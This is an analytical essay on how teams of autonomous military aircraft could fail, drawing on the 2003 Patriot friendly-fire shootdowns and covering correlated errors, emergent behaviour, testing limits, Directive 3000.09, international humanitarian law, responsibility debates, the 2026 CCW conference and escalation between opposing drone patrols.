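Organisations that test machine teams mostly publish what went right, so the best evidence about how such teams might fail comes from older automatic weapons. In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in arguing that a complex system can have an accident even when none of its parts has failed, because the parts interact unsafely. In a team of uncrewed aircraft, this could happen in at least four ways: one aircraft may pass an error to the rest, several may share a blind spot, local rules may combine into group behaviour that nobody planned, or an opponent may learn the rules and exploit them.

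### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. Three airmen died in the attacks on the aircraft.

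The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query, received no answer and fired in self-defence. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, though it appeared to the crew to be working normally. But Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shooting had no single cause. The official investigation also criticised the Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement and the crews' training.

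After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. According to the military's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

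In Hawley's (2017) different account of the launch, in *Patriot Wars*, the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. If he is right, the standby order and the automatic mode each worked as intended, but together they killed the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

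Hawley also says that the radar track was false, created by electromagnetic interference, and that when the Patriot missile's own seeker searched for a target, it found the F/A-18. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how two working radars could produce such a track. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a second radar of the same type illuminates the same aircraft, the first may mistake the second one's echo for its own. An echo that arrives a tenth of a millisecond late puts a "ghost" about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, and at some altitudes the ghost seems to fall like a ballistic missile. This is a hypothesis, though *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) relays a television report that ghost tracks had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. If Postol is right, the second radar helped to cause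 an error in the first that it should have helped to catch.

The crews had little reason to doubt the software. Earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers hadn't fully fixed this and the crews' training didn't mention it. Hawley quotes the Patriot community's emphasis on "trusting the system without question". The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Over Iraq, by contrast, there were 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel.

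A Patriot battalion isn't a machine team, because people sat at every post and the batteries didn't divide up targets among themselves. The batteries were also badly connected. The Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", and that American air-defence systems couldn't reliably match one another's tracks. Better links might have saved the Tornado, if somebody else on the network knew that it was friendly. But in the official account of the F/A-18, links also made everyone more certain of a mistake. A machine team would have more links than the Patriots had, and fewer people who might question the information sent over them.

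### An error that spreads

Suppose drone A detects a friendly jet at long range, gets no friend-or-foe reply and labels the jet hostile. It sends the label to B and C. Their radars can follow the jet but can't identify it from where they are, so they adopt A's label. The pilot's display now shows three drones tracking a hostile aircraft, but only A has tried to identify it. This is similar to the double counting of tracks described earlier, but with an identity instead of a position.

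The team's response to the error can then seem to confirm it. The team sends a jammer towards the jet it has mistaken for an enemy, and the jamming drowns out the jet's friend-or-foe replies. The drones query the jet again and receive no answer, so their confidence that it is hostile rises.

Designers can make each message record which aircraft made the identification and with what sensor. They can also make a label expire unless an aircraft renews it from its own observations. Both measures use bandwidth, and an expiry time short enough to remove a false label quickly will also remove some true ones.

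### The same blind spot twice

Aircraft can make the same mistake without exchanging messages. If two drones run the same classifier and view a jet from similar angles, an unusual view that causes one to misidentify the jet will often cause the other to do so too.

Suppose each of two drones mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both err in one in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). But if they use the same software and similar sensor data, the second may err almost every time the first does, and both would then err in almost one in 100 cases.

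The table applies this invented error rate to the 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles over Iraq. It assumes that the two machines classify each flight once and always recognise a real missile.

| Chance that the second errs when the first has | Both err | Friendly flights that both call hostile | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
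| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 205 | 4% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |

When the errors are independent, a joint alarm is right about two times in three. With a 10% overlap, it is right less than one time in five. A single machine's alarm would be right 2% of the time, so the second machine adds nothing in the bottom row. McCarthy lists treating such events as independent among the main weaknesses of conventional risk calculations.

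Adding a third drone with the same software hardly helps. A drone with an infrared camera, or one that looks at the jet from the side, is more useful even if it makes more mistakes by itself, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the other drones.

### Rules that combine badly

Two radar drones might follow a sensible rule for staying hidden, in which each switches its radar on if no other drone is transmitting and off if one is. Each checks every two seconds. If they check at different moments, one transmits and the other stays silent, as intended. If they check at the same moment, neither detects a transmission, so both switch on. Two seconds later, each detects the other and switches off. They keep switching on and off in unison, so half the time neither is watching, and the other half both reveal their positions. A test with one drone would never show this fault, and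 a test with two would miss it if they happened to check at different moments.

Some group behaviour appears only when the group grows. Aircraft flying in a line might each follow the one ahead and slightly overcorrect, moving 12 metres sideways when the aircraft ahead moves 10. If the leader of four aircraft moves 10 metres, the last one moves only about 17 metres. In a line of twenty, the last one moves about 320 metres. Engineers know this effect from lines of cars and call it string instability.

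Behaviour is called *emergent* when it arises from the interaction of many machines and no single machine's rules describe it. Swarm developers often want it because it helps the group cope with losses. Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems* that spreading autonomy across a swarm also allows each machine to be simpler and cheaper. Swarm engineers try to keep these benefits while making the group predictable and controllable.

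Others see emergence mainly as a loss of control. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) quotes a 2016 Defense Science Board study that found it hard to predict whether a group's adaptations would help or harm a military mission. Even John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, the RAND researchers who popularised military swarming in 2000, thought somebody should keep an overall view of the battle. Hälterlein argues that the benefits and the danger come from the same property, so designers can't remove the danger and keep the benefits. They can control a swarm only indirectly, by adjusting its rules. Too much interference makes the swarm less adaptable and may cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

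That argument is strong for a thousand simple drones but weaker for four aircraft with assigned roles. Both examples above have known solutions. A fixed order of priority stops the radars from blinking, and gentler corrections steady the line. A designer of a small team can also accept less adaptability to make its behaviour easier to predict. Solutions are much harder to find in advance when the surprise depends on what an enemy does.

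### An opponent who knows the rules

Suppose the four aircraft on coastal patrol follow two rules: the nearest one inspects any unknown contact, and the others spread out to cover its sector. An enemy sends a cheap decoy towards the northern end, then a second decoy, and each draws off one aircraft. The remaining two cover 100 kilometres each instead of 50, so the time between radar passes doubles at every point on the coast. All four aircraft have followed their rules correctly, but the real raid comes in at the southern end just after a pass, when the wait for the next one is longest.

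Decoys fool human crews too, but crews tend to become suspicious and warn their colleagues. Fixed software will respond to the tenth decoy as it did to the first, and so will every other team running the same version. An enemy could work out the software's rules by sending probes and watching the response, or by recovering a crashed drone. Hepworth and colleagues describe recognising swarm behaviour as a research field in its own right, and urge Australia's forces to study how an adversary might counter their swarms.

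A team can hide its rules by making some choices at random, such as sometimes ignoring a contact that looks like a decoy or sending the second-nearest aircraft. This also makes the team harder for its own testers and commanders to predict. If the opponent also has a machine team, each team will respond to the other, which raises the separate problem of escalation.

### Why testing is hard

A team of four aircraft has six links between pairs, and a team of twenty has 190. If each link can be either working or broken, the team of four has 64 possible patterns of communication, while the number for the team of twenty is 58 digits long. Test results also depend on which opponent the testers choose.

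Showing that a failure is rare takes a huge number of tests. CODE's final demonstration had four runs. Even if all four had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still have been as high as 53%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 missions, testers need about 30,000 missions in a row without one. At 20 minutes each, that is about 10,000 hours of flying.

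A simulator that runs 50 times faster than real time could run those missions in about eight days. But it contains only the effects its builders thought of, and a simulation in which every radar received only its own echoes would never produce Postol's ghosts. If engineers retrain the aircraft's software between sorties to deal with a new enemy tactic, they also can't be sure that the earlier results still apply, and they won't have eight days to rerun the missions.

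Test results may also be better than results in war, because testers usually know what is coming. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

### Safeguards and their limits

A *run-time monitor* is a small, separate program that checks commands during flight and replaces dangerous ones with a simple, safe action. Similarly, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system takes over from the pilot and pulls up when it predicts a crash. For a machine team, a monitor could enforce a boundary, a minimum height and a minimum distance between aircraft, and block any weapon release that lacks valid approval.

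A monitor can't tell whether a jet is hostile if it relies on the same sensors as the main software. A monitor that checks only its own aircraft also can't detect that half the coast is unwatched. Monitors may also conflict. If two aircraft meet head-on and one monitor turns its aircraft left while the other turns its aircraft right, both aircraft move to the same side and may still collide. The monitors therefore need a common rule, so they have to coordinate too.

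*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that software has a property for every input that meets stated assumptions. It suits small parts, such as a monitor or the rules of an auction, but whole teams are harder to verify because their possible states multiply. Twenty aircraft with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Engineers have methods that avoid checking every combination, but these work less well on large learned networks. A proof also covers only the property that was specified. If Hawley's account is right, a proof that Patriot launchers fire only when they are ready and have a target would still have held on the day the F/A-18 was lost.

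*Diverse software* addresses shared blind spots by equipping the aircraft with programs from separate developers. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Learned classifiers may well fail together too if their developers train them on the same data. Mixing suppliers also brings back the danger that two programs will interpret the same message differently.

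*Staged live-virtual tests* begin with one real aircraft and gradually add others, both real and simulated. At each stage, testers can remove an aircraft, insert a false message or let an experienced human opponent look for weaknesses. They also need to test the team with the ships, crews and aircraft around it. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down one US F/A-18 and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the investigation cited a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group. Staged tests can find many such problems, but a test with four aircraft would miss the failure described above, which appears in a line of twenty.

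*Limits on area and time* reduce the number of chances to make an error without changing the error rate. A classifier that misidentifies 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile would raise 410 false alarms over 41,000 flights, but just one if the team may attack only in a zone that 100 friendly flights enter. The Defense Science Board recommended similar limits after 2003, with safe corridors for returning aircraft. But the limits depend on good navigation, and an enemy who discovers the boundary can wait just outside it. A pilot in a damaged jet may also take the shortest way home, through the zone.

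## Who decides to fire when machines coordinate the attack?

A commander can also approve an attack by setting limits on what the team may attack, where and until when. The aircraft then carry out the attack within those limits. It is hard to say whether a person has then decided to fire, because an attack involves several decisions and a machine team can spread them over several aircraft.

### Six steps and several aircraft

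| Step | How a team can spread it |
|---|---|
| **Detect** | Any aircraft's radar or camera can find the target. |
| **Identify** | One aircraft sends a friend-or-foe query, another looks with an infrared camera, and the team combines the results. |
| **Choose the target** | The aircraft rank possible targets by scores that people wrote beforehand. |
| **Assign a shooter** | The aircraft hold an auction, or a leader picks one of them. |
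| **Approve** | A person approves the attack. The aircraft can collect the evidence, but if they also approve, the decision is no longer a person's. |
| **Release** | One aircraft fires, and another can guide the missile. |

Identifying and choosing the target matter far more than which drone fires, because these steps determine who is attacked. If two drones carry the same missile and have equally good information, which one fires makes no difference to the people under attack. A pilot who only approves the strike at the end depends on how well the aircraft have identified and chosen the target, and one drone's mistaken label can look like the whole team's finding.

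### Shot by shot, target by target, or by class

A person can approve each shot, a named target, or a whole class of targets within an area and time. Suppose a pilot leads a team against eight hostile fighters in two formations. The team needs two missiles for each fighter, the pilot takes 20 seconds over each decision, and the two sides close at 600 metres per second. (These numbers are invented.)

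| What the pilot approves | What the team settles | Time spent approving in the fight | Distance closed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 16 shots | Who fires | 320 seconds | 192 km |
| Each of 8 fighters | Who fires, when, and how many missiles | 160 seconds | 96 km |
| Each of 2 formations | The same, and which fighter to attack first | 40 seconds | 24 km |
| Any fighter of that type in a marked area for 30 minutes | The same, and which aircraft count as targets | None | None |

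The first arrangement is hardly usable against eight fighters, though it would work well against a single radar site. Approving a formation as a whole avoids most of the delay, and a person still decides which aircraft the team attacks.

In the last row, the person decides before the fight and has to foresee everything that might enter the area. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, when, or where. The Patriot's automatic mode worked in much the same way, and its operators could stop an engagement. A class approval can be reasonable for half an hour over empty sea but reckless for a day over a busy air route.

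### When the approved shooter is lost

Suppose the pilot approves an attack on a hostile jet, and the team has assigned the attack to aircraft B, which is tracking the jet with its own radar. The enemy shoots B down before B fires. Aircraft C still has missiles and takes over, but its information about the jet is 40 seconds old.

After 40 seconds at 250 metres per second, the jet could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the information were only 4 seconds old, the circle would cover about 3 square kilometres. If friendly and civilian aircraft are scattered at random, averaging one per 1,000 square kilometres, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is 0.3% after 4 seconds and 27% after 40. If one is inside, C's missile might home in on the wrong aircraft.

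Attacking a ground target raises further problems. Suppose the target is a radar vehicle beside a road, and B's camera showed nobody nearby when the pilot approved the attack. C's last picture of the road is several minutes old, so a bus could have stopped there since. C may also carry a bigger warhead, which the pilot might have had good reason to refuse even while accepting B's. Eight times as much explosive carries a blast of a given strength twice as far, over four times the area.

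The approval should still hold if the pilot approved the target rather than the aircraft that would fire, and nothing the pilot relied on has changed. For the jet, C shouldn't fire until C or a partner in contact with it has found the same jet again. C can fly closer and search without asking, since searching doesn't harm anybody.

Designers could write these conditions into the approval. It might allow an attack on one target, with a small warhead, before 14:05, and only if the target's position data is less than five seconds old. C can check each condition without contacting the pilot. If any condition isn't met, C has to request approval again, and if it can't reach the pilot, it has to hold its fire. The team will lose some good opportunities as a result.

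The software also has to keep track of which object the person approved. In 1988, with people approving every step, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as if to attack. One explanation is that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant military aircraft that was descending. A machine team merges and renumbers tracks all the time, so an approval attached to a track number could end up on the wrong aircraft.

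Aircraft C may not know whether aircraft B fired before B stopped transmitting. If B did fire, C's shot would be the second on a single approval. Near civilians, a second shot could double the harm the pilot had accepted. Since the team can't safely guess, C can wait to see whether the target survives, or the pilot can approve two shots from the start.

### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

The main American policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target:

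- A **semi-autonomous** weapon, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

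A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A team is therefore semi-autonomous if its pilot approves single shots, named fighters or a formation. It is autonomous if it may attack any fighter of a certain type in a marked area, even if the area is small and the pilot is watching. Just Security complained in July 2026 that people routinely confuse these categories.

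The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon track targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and time its own shots. The operator has to choose the target, but the definition doesn't require the operator to choose the shooter. So when C replaces B, the team stays semi-autonomous as long as C attacks the jet the pilot selected. Most of the teaming described in earlier sections would fit this less strict category. If C hits another aircraft by mistake, the directive counts that as an "unintended engagement", which the designers had a duty to make unlikely.

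Teaming also makes it unclear what counts as the weapon, because the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms. Suppose an unarmed radar drone selects a target and passes it to an armed drone, which fires. On a narrow reading, the policy doesn't cover the first drone, and the second only attacked the target it was given. On a broader and more sensible reading, the two drones together are one autonomous weapon system, because no operator selected the target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends settling this by treating any software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon system, whether or not it runs on the aircraft that fires.

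### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander also exercises judgment by setting a zone, a time limit and a class of targets, and senior officials may find that appropriate for one weapon but not for another.

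Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive leaves unclear what an appropriate level is and who decides. It also noted that the Pentagon had changed "shall" to "will" in places. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, confirmed to Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Lawfare was more favorable, finding the 2023 text close in substance to the 2012 original but clearer about which weapons need extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch and Lawfare can both be right, because the directive clearly states who must review a weapon without making clear what those reviewers should refuse.

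Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, and that it will stop or ask for more input if it can't. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets can require a new review, so retraining a machine team's software to attack a new kind of target might mean going back to the same officials.

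Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging *materiel*, meaning equipment rather than people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, such as some jammers.

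The third exemption, which the 2012 version lacked, could matter a great deal to machine teams. Drones that select and shoot down missiles aimed at one another would qualify if an operator supervised them. An approaching enemy fighter is arguably materiel too, even with a pilot inside, and a team flying deep into enemy airspace will spend much of its time defending itself. The Pentagon could interpret the exemption narrowly, but the text doesn't limit it to defense against sudden or massed attacks, as it limits the exemption for crewed vehicles.

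An exempt weapon still has to pass tests and a legal review. The tests must include an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour, which is especially relevant to teams. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 version explicitly excluded the legal review from such a waiver. The 2023 version omits this exclusion from the waiver clause, but another paragraph still requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

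### What the directive requires when the link fails

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that if the communications link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft degraded or failed, the weapon not select and engage targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause.

The change has a limited effect because a semi-autonomous weapon, by definition, may engage only targets that an operator selected, whether or not the link works. The general rule about time and area also still applies. But the old clause gave engineers a plain instruction for a lost link, the most predictable failure in a war with jamming, and they now have to infer that instruction from several other clauses.

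Neither version would have stopped C from attacking the jet after losing contact with the pilot, because the pilot had already selected that target. Whether C may rely on a position that is 40 seconds old depends on the general rules about commanders' intentions and unintended engagements, so the designers have to set the maximum age.

Losing the link affects supervision more than an approval already given, because an operator who can't reach the aircraft can't stop an engagement. A team that relies on the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons would arguably have to stop operating in that mode when the link fails, which is also when it most needs to defend itself.

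### Has the Pentagon revised it?

The Pentagon didn't revise the directive in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. There is no public sign of a new version, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon is late or has finished the text without releasing it.

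The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being possible to monitor and correct. The new text could loosen the review for machine teams or set clearer conditions for them, depending on which aim prevails.

Good rules may also have little effect on the people building the systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of ten officials about ten military AI projects. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The survey concerned a separate 2021 memo and included some early-stage projects, so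 it doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the directive also relies on monitoring after a weapon enters service.

### What the Air Force says about CCAs

In the published concepts and tests, a person authorises an attack by a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). But the plan for Emerald Flag, as La Opinión reported it, calls for human approval only where required and doesn't specify when it is required.

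Senior officials have avoided promising that a person will approve every shot. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary until January 2025, said in December 2023 that a side with a human in the loop would lose to a side without one, because software decides so much faster. He accepted human supervision but thought intervening would take too much time. After a flight in the X-62A in May 2024, he told the Associated Press he would trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. That would put a person on the loop, supervising the attack as well as the flying.

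The Air Force hasn't disclosed whether any CCA weapon mode has gone through senior review. No review is required if pilots select every target. An autonomous mode might be added to existing aircraft through a software update, so the lack of a disclosed review today is weak evidence about how the Air Force will use those aircraft in five years.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International law already governs such attacks, whatever a country's own policy allows. The main treaty text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. It sets out three duties:

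- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** They mustn't attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

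These duties bind people and states. Software can help a commander carry them out, but can't take them over in law.

Proportionality is the hardest rule to translate into numbers for an auction. An enemy radar may have great military value before a raid passes it and almost none afterwards, so a score loaded before take-off can be wrong an hour later. Splitting up an attack creates another problem. Suppose four drones attack four parts of one site, each strike is expected to kill two civilians, and each drone is programmed to refuse any strike expected to kill more than three. (The law sets no such number.) Every drone accepts its task, but the whole attack may kill eight people. Somebody has to judge proportionality for the whole attack, and no single drone's software does that unless the designers planned for it.

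Applying the rules on precautions to a team requires deciding when something has "become apparent" to it. If drone A's camera shows a bus arriving, but drone C is about to fire and never receives the picture, the pilot may not know about the bus and probably hasn't broken the law. But if the designers could easily have made A send a short "stop" message, leaving it out looks like a failure to take a feasible precaution. A well-connected team could be better at taking precautions than a lone pilot because it has more cameras, but it could also carry out the wrong attack before anyone can stop it.

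### Can responsibility disappear?

The best-known philosophical objection to autonomous weapons comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the view that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He then considers the candidates for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon:

- The **programmers** may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they can't predict everything that a system that learns and chooses for itself will do.
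- The **commander** ordered the weapon into battle but didn't choose the target. The more the weapon really decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it.
- The **machine** can't bear responsibility, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.

Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such weapons do, and that using them is therefore wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but aren't mature enough to take the blame themselves.

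Critics dispute different steps of this argument. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argues that armies already divide responsibility along a chain of command and could do the same with the developers and commanders of autonomous weapons. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare weapons to bridges. If a bridge built to an agreed tolerance collapses in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame and no injustice in that. But if the engineers ignored the tolerance, or regulators set it too low, someone is to blame. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that a commander can be responsible for what a robot does without choosing its every action.

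For the aircraft in this field, the critics have the better case. Their software chooses within limits that people set, and a commander who sends a team into a crowded area knowing its error rate deserves blame. Courts don't convict someone for every wrongful death in war even when only humans are involved. A state also remains responsible for what its armed forces do, which matters for compensation.

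But machine teams create a more practical version of Sparrow's problem. Suppose one company wrote the classifier that misidentified a jet, a second wrote the auction that gave the task to C, the Air Force set the limit on how old position data could be, and the pilot approved the target on a display that a third company designed. All of them may have met their requirements. Investigators would need to know which aircraft sent which message, but some of the records may have been destroyed with B.

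The blame may then fall on whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people are blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the loss of the F/A-18 is a plausible example, if Hawley's account is right. A pilot who has to approve sixteen shots in five minutes could easily be blamed in the same way.

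### Tracking and tracing

Many diplomats and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but the phrase doesn't explain what makes control meaningful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a bus arrives and that is a reason to stop, the system should stop.
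- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

By this standard, a person who presses a button isn't necessarily in control. A pilot who approves targets too quickly to understand them fails the tracing condition, and if nobody else meets it, the attack isn't under meaningful human control. However, a system could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot.

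If C attacked the jet using a position 40 seconds old, the attack would fail the tracking condition. The pilot approved the attack because a particular aircraft was hostile, and C can no longer tell which aircraft that is. If the approval had an expiry time and a limit on the age of the data, the team would respond to the pilot's reason even when the pilot was out of contact. The tracing condition would still require someone who understood how the team reassigns attacks, and the pilot may not have been trained in that.

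The account is more useful for finding faults than for certifying a weapon. It doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and moral reasons such as "this attack isn't worth it any more" are much harder to detect than an object such as a bus. A lawyer would also have trouble proving that someone "understands" a learned network that its own developers can't fully explain.

### The November 2026 conference

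Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Most of its 128 parties now want new rules, but decisions require consensus.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include human supervision and limits on the types of target and on how long, how widely and how often a weapon may be used. The ban on targeting people probably wouldn't cover drones that attack radars and aircraft, but the restrictions would. The area and time limits of a class approval, which are now good practice, would become legal requirements.

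About 100 countries want binding rules adopted soon, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relays Reuters. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations. Although Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want autonomous weapons, it was among those that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026).

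The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Opposing states generally argue that existing law already covers these weapons. American diplomats have also argued that autonomous functions can reduce civilian harm by making weapons more precise. That is possible, and a treaty banning every automatic function would also ban some useful safeguards. But this is a stronger argument against a general ban than against limits on area, time and targets, which a careful commander would set anyway.

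The Review Conference in Geneva ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited by the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026). The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

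The decision does more than extend the talks, because the experts now have a text to write and had already agreed on some of its elements. But it doesn't oblige anyone to accept binding rules, and any party can still block the result in 2028. Some observers therefore want states to prepare a separate process outside the convention. Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States or Russia, which still haven't joined either treaty.

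## Could machine teams start or widen a war?

A commander's limits on targets, area and time govern only one side's machines. On a disputed border, each air force writes rules for its own patrols without knowing the other's. Machine teams could contribute to a war by three routes:

- **Interaction.** Two opposing teams react to each other faster than people can follow, and a routine patrol turns into an exchange of fire.
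- **Risk-taking.** Leaders send drones where they wouldn't send pilots, so there are more incidents.
- **First-strike pressure.** Each side fears that the other will destroy its team before it can fire.

There is no public record of opposing machine teams meeting in the air. The argument that their interactions or pressure to strike first could start or widen a war therefore rests on reasoning, analogies and wargames. Risk-taking is easier to study because air defences have shot down drones for decades.

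### Two patrols and eighty seconds

Suppose that Blue and Red each have four drones patrolling their own side of a disputed boundary, a little over 40 kilometres apart. Both patrols follow the same two defensive rules:

1. Track whatever approaches.
2. Turn towards whatever tracks you, because your own radar mostly faces forwards.

One Red drone turns round at the end of a patrol leg and points at Blue for a few seconds. Blue's software classes it as approaching and tracks it. The Red drone detects the radar beam and turns towards Blue. This shrinks the distance between them, so Red's software classes Blue as approaching too, although Blue hasn't turned, and tracks it. Blue then turns towards Red. Both patrols are now approaching and tracking each other, which is what each side's rules guard against.

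Teaming makes the reaction bigger, because if the Red drones share warnings, a beam on one can make all four turn. Blue might take one drone turning for a navigation error, but four turning together look like an attack.

Each patrol is flying at 250 metres per second, so they approach each other at 500 metres per second and will meet in 80 seconds. A person has much less time to intervene. Suppose a third rule lets a drone fire in self-defence at any aircraft that is tracking it, coming closer and within 20 kilometres. Turning back at 3 g takes about 28 seconds, and the other patrol comes 7 kilometres closer in that time. A pilot who wants to keep Blue outside Red's firing distance must therefore give the order while the patrols are still 27 kilometres apart.

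| Time | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 km | The patrols are flying straight at each other |
| 26 s | 27 km | Last chance for one side to avoid firing distance by turning back alone |
| 31 s | 24.5 km | Last chance if both sides turn back at the same moment |
| 40 s | 20 km | Both patrols may fire |
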